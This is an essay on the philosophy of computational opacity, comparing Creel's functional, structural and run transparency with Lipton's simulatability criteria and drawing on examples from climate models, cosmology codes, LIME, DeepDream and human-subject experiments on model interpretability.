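# Functional, Structural and Run Transparency: Standards for Understanding Opaque Computational Systems, and What Representation Analysis Can Meet

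## Why some computational systems are opaque to experts

In the philosophy of computing, a system is transparent to the extent that a person can know how it gets from its input to its output. Opacity is the lack of transparency. The terms became common in debates over computer simulation and have since spread to machine learning, where programs derive their own procedures from data. Transparency covers several kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without another. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton another three, and the two lists overlap only in part. Researchers can now examine the inner workings of neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, but it is not obvious which of these kinds of knowledge their work can supply.

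Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register about 600 million particle collisions a second, and software discards all but 100 of them. Creel recounts in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that physicists there have considered using deep learning to do the sorting. It is faster, but nobody can reconstruct why it treats one event as interesting and another as not. Some physicists called the change a nightmare. The decisions would be opaque to them even though they have access to the software and are trained in the field.

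Creel uses "opacity" in a narrow sense, to mean the lack of transparency that remains for a skilled person who has full access to the system. This excludes two more familiar problems. A company or government may conceal how its system works, or a scientist may publish too little of the code, which disclosure would solve. Users who have all the information may still need teaching to make sense of it, as when researchers borrow a software package from another discipline.

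### Processes too long to check

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia, gave the problem its standard form. His 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* described computations that run "too fast for humans to follow in detail" (quoted in Creel). He considered a process transparent if a person could break the path from input to output into modular steps, each methodologically acceptable both by itself and in combination with the others. Long division on paper, for example, is transparent in this sense.

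Five years later, Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, turned the description into a definition. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. It is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Epistemic opacity applies to almost anything a person has not yet studied, and may no longer apply once the person studies it. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, because no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand them. Sharing the work among many people does not help in the way it helps with a long proof.

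Humphreys leaves open what counts as relevant and admits that it varies with the kind of process. For example, one mathematician may need a proof step that another finds too trivial to mention. Greif concludes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that opacity therefore depends on what a particular person wants from a model, as well as on how much information people in general can handle.

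Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, analyze the definition by treating a computation as a justification of its result. The relevant elements are then the steps of an argument, which a person can fail to know in two ways. She may lack access to them, because the machine generates and discards them too quickly or because her memory is too small. Or she may have access to every step but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all in finite time. Their final wording joins the two failures with an "and", though the argument leading up to it requires only one. The failure to survey is the one that matters for someone with full access.

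How much checking a process needs depends on what the checker already knows. Someone who understands the half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits, can take its output as justified without tracing its gates each time, so a "hello world" program in machine code need not be opaque to her. Longer programs are too much for her to check, but only in practice, since we can imagine without contradiction a human who surveys a trillion steps. Durán and Formanek therefore read Humphreys's "impossible" as impossible for people with limited time, space and mental capacity.

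A complete record of a computation does not necessarily make it understandable either. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, and the reader would still have to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Crooked Timber's blog post *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to large language models. Neither users nor engineers can survey the steps that lead to such a model's output in real time, and it is doubtful that they could always do so afterwards. The second point seems to me the more serious one, or at least the one that survives Creel's objection that speed is irrelevant.

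Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulation and machine learning has sources other than human limits.

### Errors that nobody can place

Climate models can also be opaque to experts. A global climate model simulates the circulation of air and oceans with equations for the transfer of mass and energy. Some processes, such as cloud formation, are too small for the model's grid, so modellers represent them with simplified sub-models, and the full model is built up from such parts. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) define analytic understanding as the ability to tell how far each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. They conclude that achieving it in complex climate models is "either extremely difficult or even impossible".

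Lenhard and Winsberg argue that climate models are opaque to experts because of the way the models grow. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin 2023) sets out their reasons at length. Sub-models exchange values while the simulation runs, so the output comes from their interaction and cannot be split into a separate result for each one. If a new cloud sub-model changes the response to aerosols, the cause may be the simulated clouds themselves or their effect on the chemistry or vegetation. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy" modularity.

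Kludges also make systems opaque. These are local fixes that programmers add because they make the whole program work, with no theoretical reason behind them. Suppose an error in the ocean code makes a climate model half a degree too warm, and a programmer adjusts the cloud code to compensate. A colleague who later corrects the ocean code will find the model half a degree too cold, and may well blame the correction. Later code comes to depend on earlier code, including its kludges, which makes them hard to remove. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls this generative entrenchment. Observations can then test the model as a whole, but cannot confirm or refute its individual parts. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that kludging and tuning are to some extent inevitable in building complex simulations.

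O'Loughlin answers that climate scientists do trace errors. When a model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research gave surface temperatures that were too high with new emissions data, scientists ran it nearly 300 times in varying configurations and identified the cloud components as the primary cause. A defender of Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that this does not fix the clouds' exact share of the blame. O'Loughlin foresees the reply and points out that it would rule out every diagnosis in advance, which makes it odd that Lenhard and Winsberg should cite evidence at all. (They cite projects for comparing climate models, whose organisers postponed or dropped the goal of attributing errors to components.)

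O'Loughlin is right to reject the claim that attribution is impossible. The example still gives fairly good support to the milder claim that attribution is extremely difficult, since finding one error took nearly 300 runs. He attributes much of the difficulty to the comparison projects, which involve dozens of models from different institutions, and less to the entanglement within any single model. The scientists found the source of the error by varying the configuration and observing how the output changed, rather than by reading the code.

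### Doing without transparency, or with part of it

In 2004, Humphreys advised scientists to "abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" where opacity cannot be eliminated. He recommended that they improve their models by trial and error, treating whatever lies between a model's general equations and its solutions as a black box.

Julian Newman thinks this retreat is unnecessary. Durán and Formanek discuss his view that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering and that a program with a good modular design is not opaque. They reply that good engineering also produces opacity, because programmers deliberately hide details that are essential at a lower level of the machine but irrelevant at the level where they work. Someone who benefits from this hiding cannot relate the program to what the hardware does.

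Durán and Formanek base trust in simulations on reliability. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say why the process works. On this view, a scientist can accept a simulation's result without surveying the computation, provided that there is evidence from outside the computation that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the record of earlier successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. Verification checks that the program approximates the true solutions of its equations, and validation checks that the equations represent their target well enough.

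The February 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) collects objections. John Symons and Jack Horner argue that software errors are not randomly distributed, so a sample of good runs is weak evidence about untried runs, and a typical program has far too many paths to test them all. Alvarado argues that people need to know how an instrument fails, which requires knowing about its internals. I would add that the strength of the four sources varies with the case. Weather forecasts can be checked against the weather every day, but a projection for the end of the century has no such record, and scientists often turn to simulation exactly where observations are sparse.

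Creel agrees that a record of success counts, but she does not think it can replace transparency. Some explanations identify parts and the causal relations between them, which no list of inputs and outputs supplies. Transparency also helps scientists find artifacts, which are results caused by a fault in the system, and often the only way to check a computation is with another computation. Creel divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion. Each can be achieved without the others, so a scientist who cannot get all three can still look for the one the task requires.

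Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main limit on scientists' understanding of the world through a model is weak evidence linking the model to its target, which she calls link uncertainty, and not the model's opacity. Anyone can follow the rules of Thomas Schelling's segregation simulation, in which residents move if fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of their own type, but the simulation explained no actual city until researchers found evidence that such preferences drive real moves. Sullivan treats understanding the model itself as a separate aim.

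### Neural networks

The problem takes a new form with neural networks, because nobody writes the procedure that the finished system follows. A network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers, and each unit does a small calculation on the numbers it receives. For example, a unit might receive two numbers, a and b, and compute max(0, 2a − b), which is 2a − b, or zero if that is negative. It gives 5 when a = 3 and b = 1, and 0 when a = 1 and b = 4. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a score for each kind of object that a photograph might show.

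The 2 and the −1 in this unit are *weights*, which training sets and which stay the same for every later input. The 5 and the 0 are *activations*, which change with the input.

Training corrects the weights in small steps. Suppose the correct output for a = 3 and b = 1 is 4, so the unit's output is too high by 1. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts each weight to reduce the error, by an amount proportional to the error and to the input that weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.01, the first weight falls by 0.01 × 1 × 3, to 1.97, and the second by 0.01 × 1 × 1, to −1.01. The unit now gives 4.90. Training a large network repeats such corrections across millions or billions of weights and a vast number of examples.

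That rule for correcting weights is the *learning algorithm*. Engineers choose it and can write it down. The *learned algorithm* is the procedure the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs, and engineers do not choose it, at least not directly. They can read it off the weights of a one-unit network, but reading the weights of a large network does not tell them what the procedure is. Creel notes that someone with the weights and an image could trace the responses of thousands of neurons (her word for the units) through to the final classification and still not know why the network got the image right or how much each neuron contributed.

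Climate modellers face a similar difficulty, but they at least know which code represents clouds and which represents sea ice, whereas nobody assigned functions to a network's units. Anyone with full access can record the activations, but, as with Weinberg's mountain of tape, it is hard to recognise anything in the record. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a network's activations. *Representation analysis* is the wider study of what activations encode and how the encoded properties, or features, relate to one another.

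## What functional, structural and run transparency each require

Creel's three forms of transparency are forms of knowledge, so disclosure alone does not achieve any of them. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) lists what a developer could disclose for each: pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in plain steps) for functional transparency, documented source code for structural transparency, and logs for run transparency. An assessor still has to check whether this material is accurate and whether someone who has studied it can answer new questions about the system.

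### Functional transparency

A system is functionally transparent to a person who knows which algorithm it carries out as a whole. Creel also describes this as knowing the high-level, logical rules by which the system turns an input into an output. An algorithm in her sense is an abstract mathematical object, and a program is one realisation of it. Merge sort, for example, puts a list in order by splitting it in half repeatedly until every piece holds a single item, then merging the pieces in pairs, each time taking the smaller of the two items at the front. Two programs written in different languages, with differently arranged parts, can both carry out merge sort.

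Functional transparency requires knowing the rules by which a system gets from input to output, including for inputs nobody has tried yet. Predicting the outputs correctly is not enough. Insertion sort, which takes items one at a time and slots each into its place among those already sorted, gives the same output as merge sort for any list of numbers, so correct predictions cannot show which of the two a program uses. Counting comparisons can distinguish them, because for 1,000 numbers in random order, merge sort needs fewer than 10,000 comparisons and insertion sort about 250,000.

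Creel's first example of a functionally opaque system comes from genetic programming, a form of machine learning that loosely imitates natural selection. The computer starts with a large pool of program fragments, called chromosomes. It assembles them into programs, runs these on a task and keeps the ones that do best. It then swaps fragments between the programs it kept, alters some at random, and repeats the procedure. The final program may perform well and still consist of long, unintuitive code that no person designed. Its makers will know what class of algorithms it belongs to, but that isn't enough to know the algorithm itself.

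People did write the code in Creel's second example, the climate model, but the trouble there comes from kludges. A modeller asked for the algorithm will describe the equations for air and ocean circulation and the sub-models for clouds, ice and vegetation, but will leave out the line somebody added to cancel an error elsewhere, even though it affects the output. Creel argues that such fixes may change which algorithm the program carries out. If they do, the modeller has described a different algorithm from the one that runs.

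An assessor can check for functional transparency by asking whether the stated rules account for what the program does, including its odd behaviour. It is less clear how many kludges a program can contain before it stops being functionally transparent. A modeller could include one half-degree correction in the description, but could hardly include thousands.

In machine learning, a learning algorithm produces a second, learned algorithm. Creel uses "functional transparency" for knowledge of either, but encourages people who apply her scheme to make finer distinctions where these help. An assessor should insist on distinguishing the two algorithms, because someone can know exactly how gradient descent works without having any idea what procedure it produced.

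### Structural transparency

Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Creel requires a person to understand how the code as written produces the program's result, which takes more than being able to read it. The person must know the program's parts, what each one does, and how they work together. This knowledge can be shown in an accurate architecture diagram, by predicting the effect of changing a given part, or by knowing where to look when the output is wrong.

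Most programs depend on code that their programmers did not write and often do not fully understand. Creel gives the example of Python's integration functions, which accept many kinds of data but may not treat them as the programmer expects. Suppose such a function treats measurements as one second apart unless the programmer specifies otherwise. If hers are a tenth of a second apart and she does not specify this, the result will be ten times too large, and no error message will appear. She can trace her own code line by line without finding the mistake, because it comes from a mismatch between what she expects the function to do and what it does.

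Her larger example concerns CLASS and CAMB, two software packages that cosmologists use to calculate what they should observe if the universe has certain properties. Creel writes that scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with both packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that the cosmology community had not known about. Her source, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (Krause, Eifler, Zuntz and colleagues, 2017), does not quite support this. It compares two larger programs, CosmoSIS, which calls CAMB, and CosmoLike, which calls CLASS. The first rounds of comparison uncovered coding errors, but the paper does not locate them in CLASS or CAMB. Later rounds dealt with numerical details such as the accuracy of integration and the interpolation of look-up tables.

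Comparing only final results can miss errors that cancel each other out. Krause and colleagues also compared intermediate quantities, such as distances and growth factors, and varied each of the model's 27 parameters in turn while holding the others fixed.

A direct comparison of CLASS and CAMB from six years earlier illustrates structural transparency better. In *The Cosmic Linear Anisotropy Solving System (CLASS) III*, Lesgourgues (2011) explains that the two packages solve the same physical equations, but that, apart from one module, CLASS was new code in another language with different numerical methods. He used both to predict the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Even with CAMB's accuracy settings well raised, the predicted temperature patterns differed by up to 0.7 per cent, and raising the settings further did not reduce the difference.

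Lesgourgues found the reason in CAMB's code. The accuracy settings controlled most of the numbers that determine its precision, but a few were fixed in individual modules. One was the number of points at which CAMB sampled the thermal history of the universe. He raised it from 10,000 to 100,000, refined the sampling of certain mathematical functions, and increased the accuracy settings again. The predicted temperature patterns now agreed to 0.01 per cent almost everywhere.

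A second discrepancy, in how matter clumps at very small scales, came from the order of the calculations. CAMB calculated the speed of sound in ordinary matter before correcting for reionisation, the period when light from the first stars and galaxies stripped electrons from the surrounding gas. CLASS calculated it after the correction. Lesgourgues checked the explanation by switching reionisation off in CLASS, and the discrepancy disappeared.

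Nobody could tell from the shared equations where the differences came from. Lesgourgues could name the lines of code responsible and show what happened when he changed them, which is the sort of answer an assessor should want. The comparison showed only that something was wrong. Both packages calculate how the first atoms formed with the same separately written module, RECFAST, which CLASS uses in translation. The comparison could not have revealed an error in RECFAST that affected both packages alike.

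### Run transparency

Run transparency is knowledge of a program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and input data. To explain what happened in that run and why it produced its output, an assessor needs a record of the input data, the machine, the software versions and the program's intermediate values. Creel thinks this knowledge exposes faults that arise when a program runs on defective hardware, receives unexpected data, or is translated into machine code by a compiler or interpreter.

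Her hardware example is balloon-borne telescopes that measure the cosmic microwave background from the edge of space. Cosmic rays, which are energetic particles from space, can corrupt the data by flipping a bit in the electronics from 0 to 1 or back. Engineers therefore use circuits that resist such flips and can detect and repair those that occur.

Cosmic rays can cause faults without flipping a bit. According to *SPIDER* (2017), which describes a balloon-borne telescope of that name, they caused brief glitches in each detector's signal about every three minutes during the telescope's 2015 flight. The scientists could flag and remove these glitches.

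The Planck satellite offers a clearer case of flipped bits. From August 2009, the output of single channels in one of its instruments occasionally jumped, though nobody had sent a command. *Planck early results. III* (2011) traces the jumps to single bits changing in the circuit that sets the amplification, presumably because of cosmic rays. There were 38 by the end of September 2010, about one every 11 days, and they affected different channels and different bits. To explain a jump, the engineers needed to know which setting had changed and when, which they could not have learned by studying the instrument's algorithms and code.

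Without such a record, the cause of a fault may never be known. Astronomy (2026) describes a glitch in a Mario video game, in which the character suddenly jumped upwards during a player's live stream. Another member of the gaming community reproduced the movement by changing one bit of the stored value for Mario's height. A flipped bit is therefore a good candidate for the cause of the original glitch, but this has not been confirmed. Reproducing the movement took a good understanding of the program, but confirming the cause would take knowledge of the original run.

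Creel's other example concerns input data. When deciding on bail or sentences, some American courts consult computer-generated risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. These scores often use the number of earlier arrests. Suppose two men have each committed the same offence ten times, but the police arrested the first man four times and the second twice because they patrol the first man's neighbourhood more heavily. The first man gets a higher score for the same conduct. This can happen even if the algorithm and code contain no mistakes, so examining them won't reveal the problem. Creel says one has to know how the data were collected, how they are distributed, and how the software uses them.

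This stretches the idea of a single run. A complete log of the first man's assessment would contain the entry "prior arrests: 4", which is true. The bias can be seen only by comparing arrests with offences across many people, and it affects every run that uses such data. If risk scores count as an example, run transparency must include knowing where the input came from, and an assessor should not accept a log alone as proof of run transparency.

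### Whether the three forms come apart

Creel maintains that a person can have any one of the three forms of transparency without the others. She argues for this partly by criticising earlier accounts in which one form brings another with it. Humphreys, for example, expected that breaking a computation into acceptable steps would also provide an explicit algorithm. Creel replies that breaking a program into steps is too easy to provide that, since one can always trace the path a program took, and programmers already divide most modern code into functions with defined tasks. A person can follow all of these steps without seeing how they combine to carry out the algorithm or how much each contributed to the result.

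A trace also follows only one input. The shortest path through a program may end immediately in an error message, and someone who traces it learns almost nothing about the rest of the program. No one can trace every path, because the number of possible inputs is infinite. To know how the program will treat inputs in general, a person needs a model of its parts and how they relate.

Creel objects to Lenhard and Winsberg's standard of analytic understanding on the grounds that locating a success or failure in one part of a model does not explain it. She cites the economist Ray Fair's model of American elections, in which a strong economy outweighs the other factors and keeps the governing party in power. The correlation is fairly robust, and we can identify the factor the predictions depend on, but not the process by which a strong economy wins elections.

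The objection is sound, but Fair's model is an odd example of it. Anyone can inspect the model's calculation, but knowledge about voters is missing. Sullivan calls this kind of gap between a model and the world link uncertainty. The climate model O'Loughlin describes, whose surface temperatures were too high, fits the argument better. After nearly 300 runs, the scientists could identify the cloud components as the primary cause, but not the rule in the cloud code that produced the excess heat.

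Merge sort allows a cleaner test, because a person can know the whole algorithm. A programmer who reads in a reliable manual that a ready-made sorting function uses merge sort knows the algorithm without having seen the code. She does not know, for instance, how the code finds the middle of the list. Suppose it adds the first and last positions and divides by two, on a machine whose largest whole number is 2,147,483,647. With a list of much more than a billion items, the sum can exceed that number, and the program may then crash or sort wrongly, although merge sort itself has no such limit.

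Now suppose she has also studied the code and it contains no mistakes. She runs it on the list 5, 2, 4, 3. In binary, 5 is 101 and 1 is 001, so one flipped bit can turn a stored 5 into a 1. The output depends on when the bit flips.

| When the stored 5 becomes a 1 | Output |
|---|---|
| Never | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Before the sorting starts | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| After the program has sorted each half, before it merges them | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
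| After the last merge | 2, 3, 4, 1 |

She would notice the last two errors, because the numbers are out of order. But 1, 2, 3, 4 is a sorted list, and her knowledge of the algorithm and the code gives her no reason to doubt it. She can discover the error only by comparing the output with the original list or consulting a record of memory faults.

The code can still affect how much damage a flipped bit does. If the program added up the numbers before and after sorting, it would find 14 and 10 in the last two rows of the table and could report a fault, though it would miss a flip that came before the first addition. Something similar seems to have happened in aviation. In October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched suddenly in flight, injuring 22 people. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that the incident led to a mass grounding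 of Airbus jets for a software modification. *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule* (Thompson, 2026) links the grounding to a flight-computer fault associated with solar radiation. The remedy was to change the code on a whole fleet, even though radiation of this kind strikes one computer on one flight.

Run transparency does not guarantee functional or structural transparency either. A full log of the sorting program would list every comparison and move, but a reader who had never heard of merge sort could check each entry without recognising the algorithm.

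Creel's claim is weakest where it separates structural from functional transparency. If structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm, it seems to require knowing which algorithm that is. Someone who understands why the sorting program splits and merges already knows merge sort. Kearns makes the related point that in certain settings a model's source code will plausibly yield an acceptable description of its algorithm. Creel herself allows that one can often establish functional transparency by surveying the code. Her argument against Humphreys does not settle whether structural transparency can occur without functional transparency, because by her own account his step-by-step decomposition is only a partial form of structural transparency.

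In her defense, she also describes structural transparency as understanding how the code brings about the program's *result*, without mentioning the algorithm. A maintainer might know what every fragment of an evolved program does to the output and still be unable to state a rule for the whole program that is shorter than the code. On this reading, someone can have structural transparency without functional transparency, though mostly in large or messy programs, while in small, well-written ones the two tend to occur together.

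Inferring code from an algorithm fails more often than the reverse. Kearns notes that many programs can realise the same algorithm, and that run transparency depends on facts about input data and hardware that neither an algorithm nor its code contains. An assessor can therefore accept a reading of the source code as evidence of functional transparency, provided that the reader can then state the algorithm, but not as evidence of run transparency.

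### Two methods that are hard to classify

Creel applies her scheme to two methods for making machine-learning systems less opaque. The first is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It explains single predictions of a classifier, a program that assigns its inputs to categories, without looking inside the program. Suppose a diagnostic system gives a patient's record a score of 0.9 for flu. LIME submits many slightly altered versions of the record and collects their scores. If deleting "sneeze" lowers the score by about 0.5, deleting "headache" lowers it by 0.2, adding "fatigue" lowers it by 0.1, and other changes hardly matter, LIME fits a linear model with those three weights. The doctor sees sneeze, headache and the absence of fatigue listed as the reasons for predicting flu. The linear model holds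 only for records similar to this patient's.

Creel counts this as partial functional transparency, because it gives a high-level account of what mattered to one decision without giving the whole algorithm. In her view, it adds nothing to structural or run transparency. She admits that the original system weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors and never builds a linear model with three symptoms, and she calls the explanation "ersatz". It can still reveal strange correlations. If toe injuries counted towards a diagnosis of myopia, for example, a doctor would want to know why.

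Even "partial" may overstate what LIME provides, because it describes part of the system's behaviour, and one can know the behaviour without knowing the algorithm. Merge sort and insertion sort, for example, produce the same lists in different ways. Similarly, LIME would give the same explanation for any two classifiers that scored these records alike, however differently they worked.

The description may also be wrong. *Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (2019) warns that an explanation derived after training can mislead if it does not match how the model behaves. The paper instead proposes training a flexible model to behave, near each input, roughly like a simple one, such as a linear model or a decision tree. It also calls this property "functional transparency", but a model could have it without anyone knowing the model's algorithm, which Creel's definition requires. An assessor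 who meets the phrase in the machine-learning literature should check which definition applies.

Such explanations may also have something to do with run transparency. Kearns discusses integrated gradients, a method that marks the areas of a retinal photograph that pushed a diagnostic network towards or away from a diagnosis of eye disease. He classifies the result as both functional and run transparency because it concerns part of the decision procedure and features of one particular image. By that reasoning, LIME's list also has a run component, since it starts from one patient's record.

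The second method is DeepDream, a visualisation tool from Google for networks that recognise objects in photographs. As Creel describes it, the researchers started with an image of random noise, used the network to determine which of two random changes brought the image closer to "dumbbell", and repeated this many times. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also the forearms and biceps lifting them. The researchers suspected that no training picture had shown a dumbbell without an arm, and treated the arms as an error. Researchers usually correct such errors by retraining the network, in this case with pictures of dumbbells alone. Creel remarks that calling the arms an error is a normative decision. People make dumbbells to lift them, so one could argue that a lifting arm is part of the concept.

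Creel classifies DeepDream as increasing run transparency because it revealed features of the training data. This fits poorly with her definition. The researchers made the pictures by using the finished network repeatedly, not by recording one occasion on which it classified a photograph. They found that an arm in a picture makes the network more likely to classify it as a dumbbell. This disposition stays the same over time and across machines until somebody retrains the network. Knowing about it therefore means knowing something about the rules of the learned algorithm, which Creel elsewhere places under functional transparency. She also writes that visualisation supports a high-level understanding of which features the algorithm uses.

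Her classification might be defended, but it seems more accurate to say that DeepDream gave partial functional transparency about the learned algorithm, together with a hypothesis about the training run. The defence is that training is itself a run of the learning algorithm, with the training photographs as input data, so pictures that reveal something about those photographs would increase the transparency of that run. But they reveal it only indirectly. The researchers themselves wrote "maybe", and other explanations are possible. Arms might be easier to detect than metal bars, so that the network came to rely on them even though it had seen plenty of dumbbells lying on the floor. To check, someone would have to count the training photographs that show dumbbells without arms.

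### Choosing a form to suit a purpose

Creel thinks that fully reducing opacity requires all three forms of transparency, but that one can be enough for a particular goal. *Transparency* (2017), a workshop paper on the motives for making intelligent systems transparent, likewise recommends asking which types of transparency help whom, and in which contexts, and adds that transparency can make matters worse.

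A doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis wants reasons in medical terms. LIME supplies something like this, whereas Creel says a step-by-step record of the original system's calculations would be useless to the doctor. The doctor can also compare the symptoms LIME lists with the patient's. If the list includes sneezing and the patient does not sneeze, somebody may have entered the wrong data.

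How much the doctor gains depends on what she already knows. Kearns points out that an ophthalmologist can judge whether the areas marked on a retinal photograph are the right kind of lesion. As a layperson, he probably could not tell a lesion from a speck of dust on the lens, and would rely more on how often experts had agreed with the system.

When the maintainer of the diagnostic system discovers that it counts toe injuries towards myopia, he knows that something is wrong but not what to change. To find that out he needs structural transparency, the kind that allowed Lesgourgues to find the fixed numbers in CAMB. If the fault is intermittent, as it was on the Planck satellite, even a complete understanding of the code will not be enough. He will also need run transparency, to find out what happened in the runs that went wrong.

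The form of transparency a scientist needs depends on the question. A physicist who hopes to learn some physics from a successful classifier needs to know its rules. Creel mentions that Thomas Roxlo and Matthew Reece have used visualisations similar to DeepDream's to describe the criteria that classifiers use to sort particle collisions. If the same physicist sees one strange collision in the data and wonders whether it was real, she needs to know the state of the detector and the computer at that moment, because the general rules will not help her much. To check whether a simulation solves its equations correctly, she has to understand the code.

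One form of transparency is enough only if there is some reason to think nothing is wrong at the other levels. The doctor who relies on LIME's list assumes that the code has no serious faults and that the hardware works, and a good record may justify that assumption. A defendant challenging a risk score is in a worse position. Even if a court gave him the complete algorithm and it was simple enough to check by hand, he would not learn that the arrest data were skewed.

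## What simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency each require

Creel's three forms of transparency apply to any computer program, while Lipton's three criteria come from machine learning, where people commonly claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked what that claim could mean. He counts a model as transparent if we understand how it works. He distinguishes this from post-hoc explanations, which may provide useful information about a model without showing how it works. Simulatability concerns the model as a whole, decomposability its individual parts, and algorithmic transparency the learning algorithm that produced it.

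### Simulatability

Lipton writes that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate the whole model at once. More concretely, he asks that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters, such as its weights, and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Creel thinks these are two different demands. She seems right, since someone can do a long sum correctly without ever thinking of all of it at once. An assessor can test with precision only whether a person can step through the calculations.

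A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With five inputs, a person who takes five seconds per multiplication can do the multiplications in 25 seconds. A small neural network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels might have 784 inputs, 100 units in the middle layer and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Every input goes to every middle unit, which requires 78,400 multiplications, and the last layer requires another 1,000. At the same speed, the 79,400 multiplications would take about 110 hours, not counting the additions. The person could skip the blank pixels, but if 150 pixels contain ink, the remaining 16,000 multiplications would still take about 22 hours for one digit.

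A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, such as whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees. The result of each test determines which one comes next. A full tree of depth 20 contains 2²⁰ − 1 tests, over a million, but any one prediction uses only 20 of them.

| Model | Size | Steps per prediction | Time at 5 seconds a step |
|---|---|---|---|
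| Linear, five inputs | 5 weights | 5 multiplications | 25 seconds |
| Network, 784-100-10 | 79,400 weights | 79,400 multiplications | 110 hours |
| Full tree, depth 20 | 1,048,575 questions | 20 comparisons | 100 seconds |

For this reason, Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of the computation. Reading the whole tree at five seconds a question would take two months without a break. The tree is about 13 times larger than the network, but each of its predictions takes nearly 4,000 times fewer steps. Someone who calls the tree simulatable therefore has to say which subtype they mean.

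Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. People might disagree about whether an hour is reasonable, but hardly about the 158 years that a model with a billion weights would take, even if each prediction used each weight only once. He also concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, because a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

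To check simulatability, an assessor can give people the model's parameters and some inputs, ask them to work out the outputs within a preset time limit, and compare their answers with the model's. The assessor should also decide beforehand how to lay out the parameters and whether people may use a calculator, since both will affect the result.

### Experiments with people

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, ran such a test with 1,000 people recruited online. Each person worked through a decision tree, a tiny neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear model that converts its total into a number between 0 and 1. The models had two to five inputs, identified only by labels such as a and b. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other models as worksheets with a blank for every product and sum.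 One of the networks needed only 18 multiplications.

Half the answers were yes and half were no, so guessing would be right half the time. Participants then had to say what the answer would be if one input changed slightly, this time without blanks for redoing the calculation. The percentages below are for the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried throughout.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right after the change | Right on both |
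|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that all three models are simulatable because people did better than chance on each, which is a weak standard. If everyone who failed to work out the answer guessed, the network's score of 60 per cent means that only about one person in five simulated it, compared with just over half for the tree. After the change to the input, answers about the network were no better than guesses. So even people who had filled in every blank may have learned little about how the network would respond to a slightly different case.

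Simulation took longer as the number of operations grew, and some people spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, counting arithmetic, comparisons and memory look-ups. They caution that they tested no trees or logistic regressions of that size, so the cause could be something about networks other than the number of operations. The digit-reading network needs almost 800 times the suggested 100 operations, counting only multiplications.

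A person who can step through a model may not do it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight features of the apartment, and its weights were either visible or hidden. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones.

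People who could see the two-feature model's weights came closest. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the analysis that produced the finding about eight weights, but the finding is still awkward for the view that simulatability is a property of the model alone. Eight multiplications take 40 seconds, so the model easily meets Lipton's criterion, but presumably most participants glanced at the weights and guessed.

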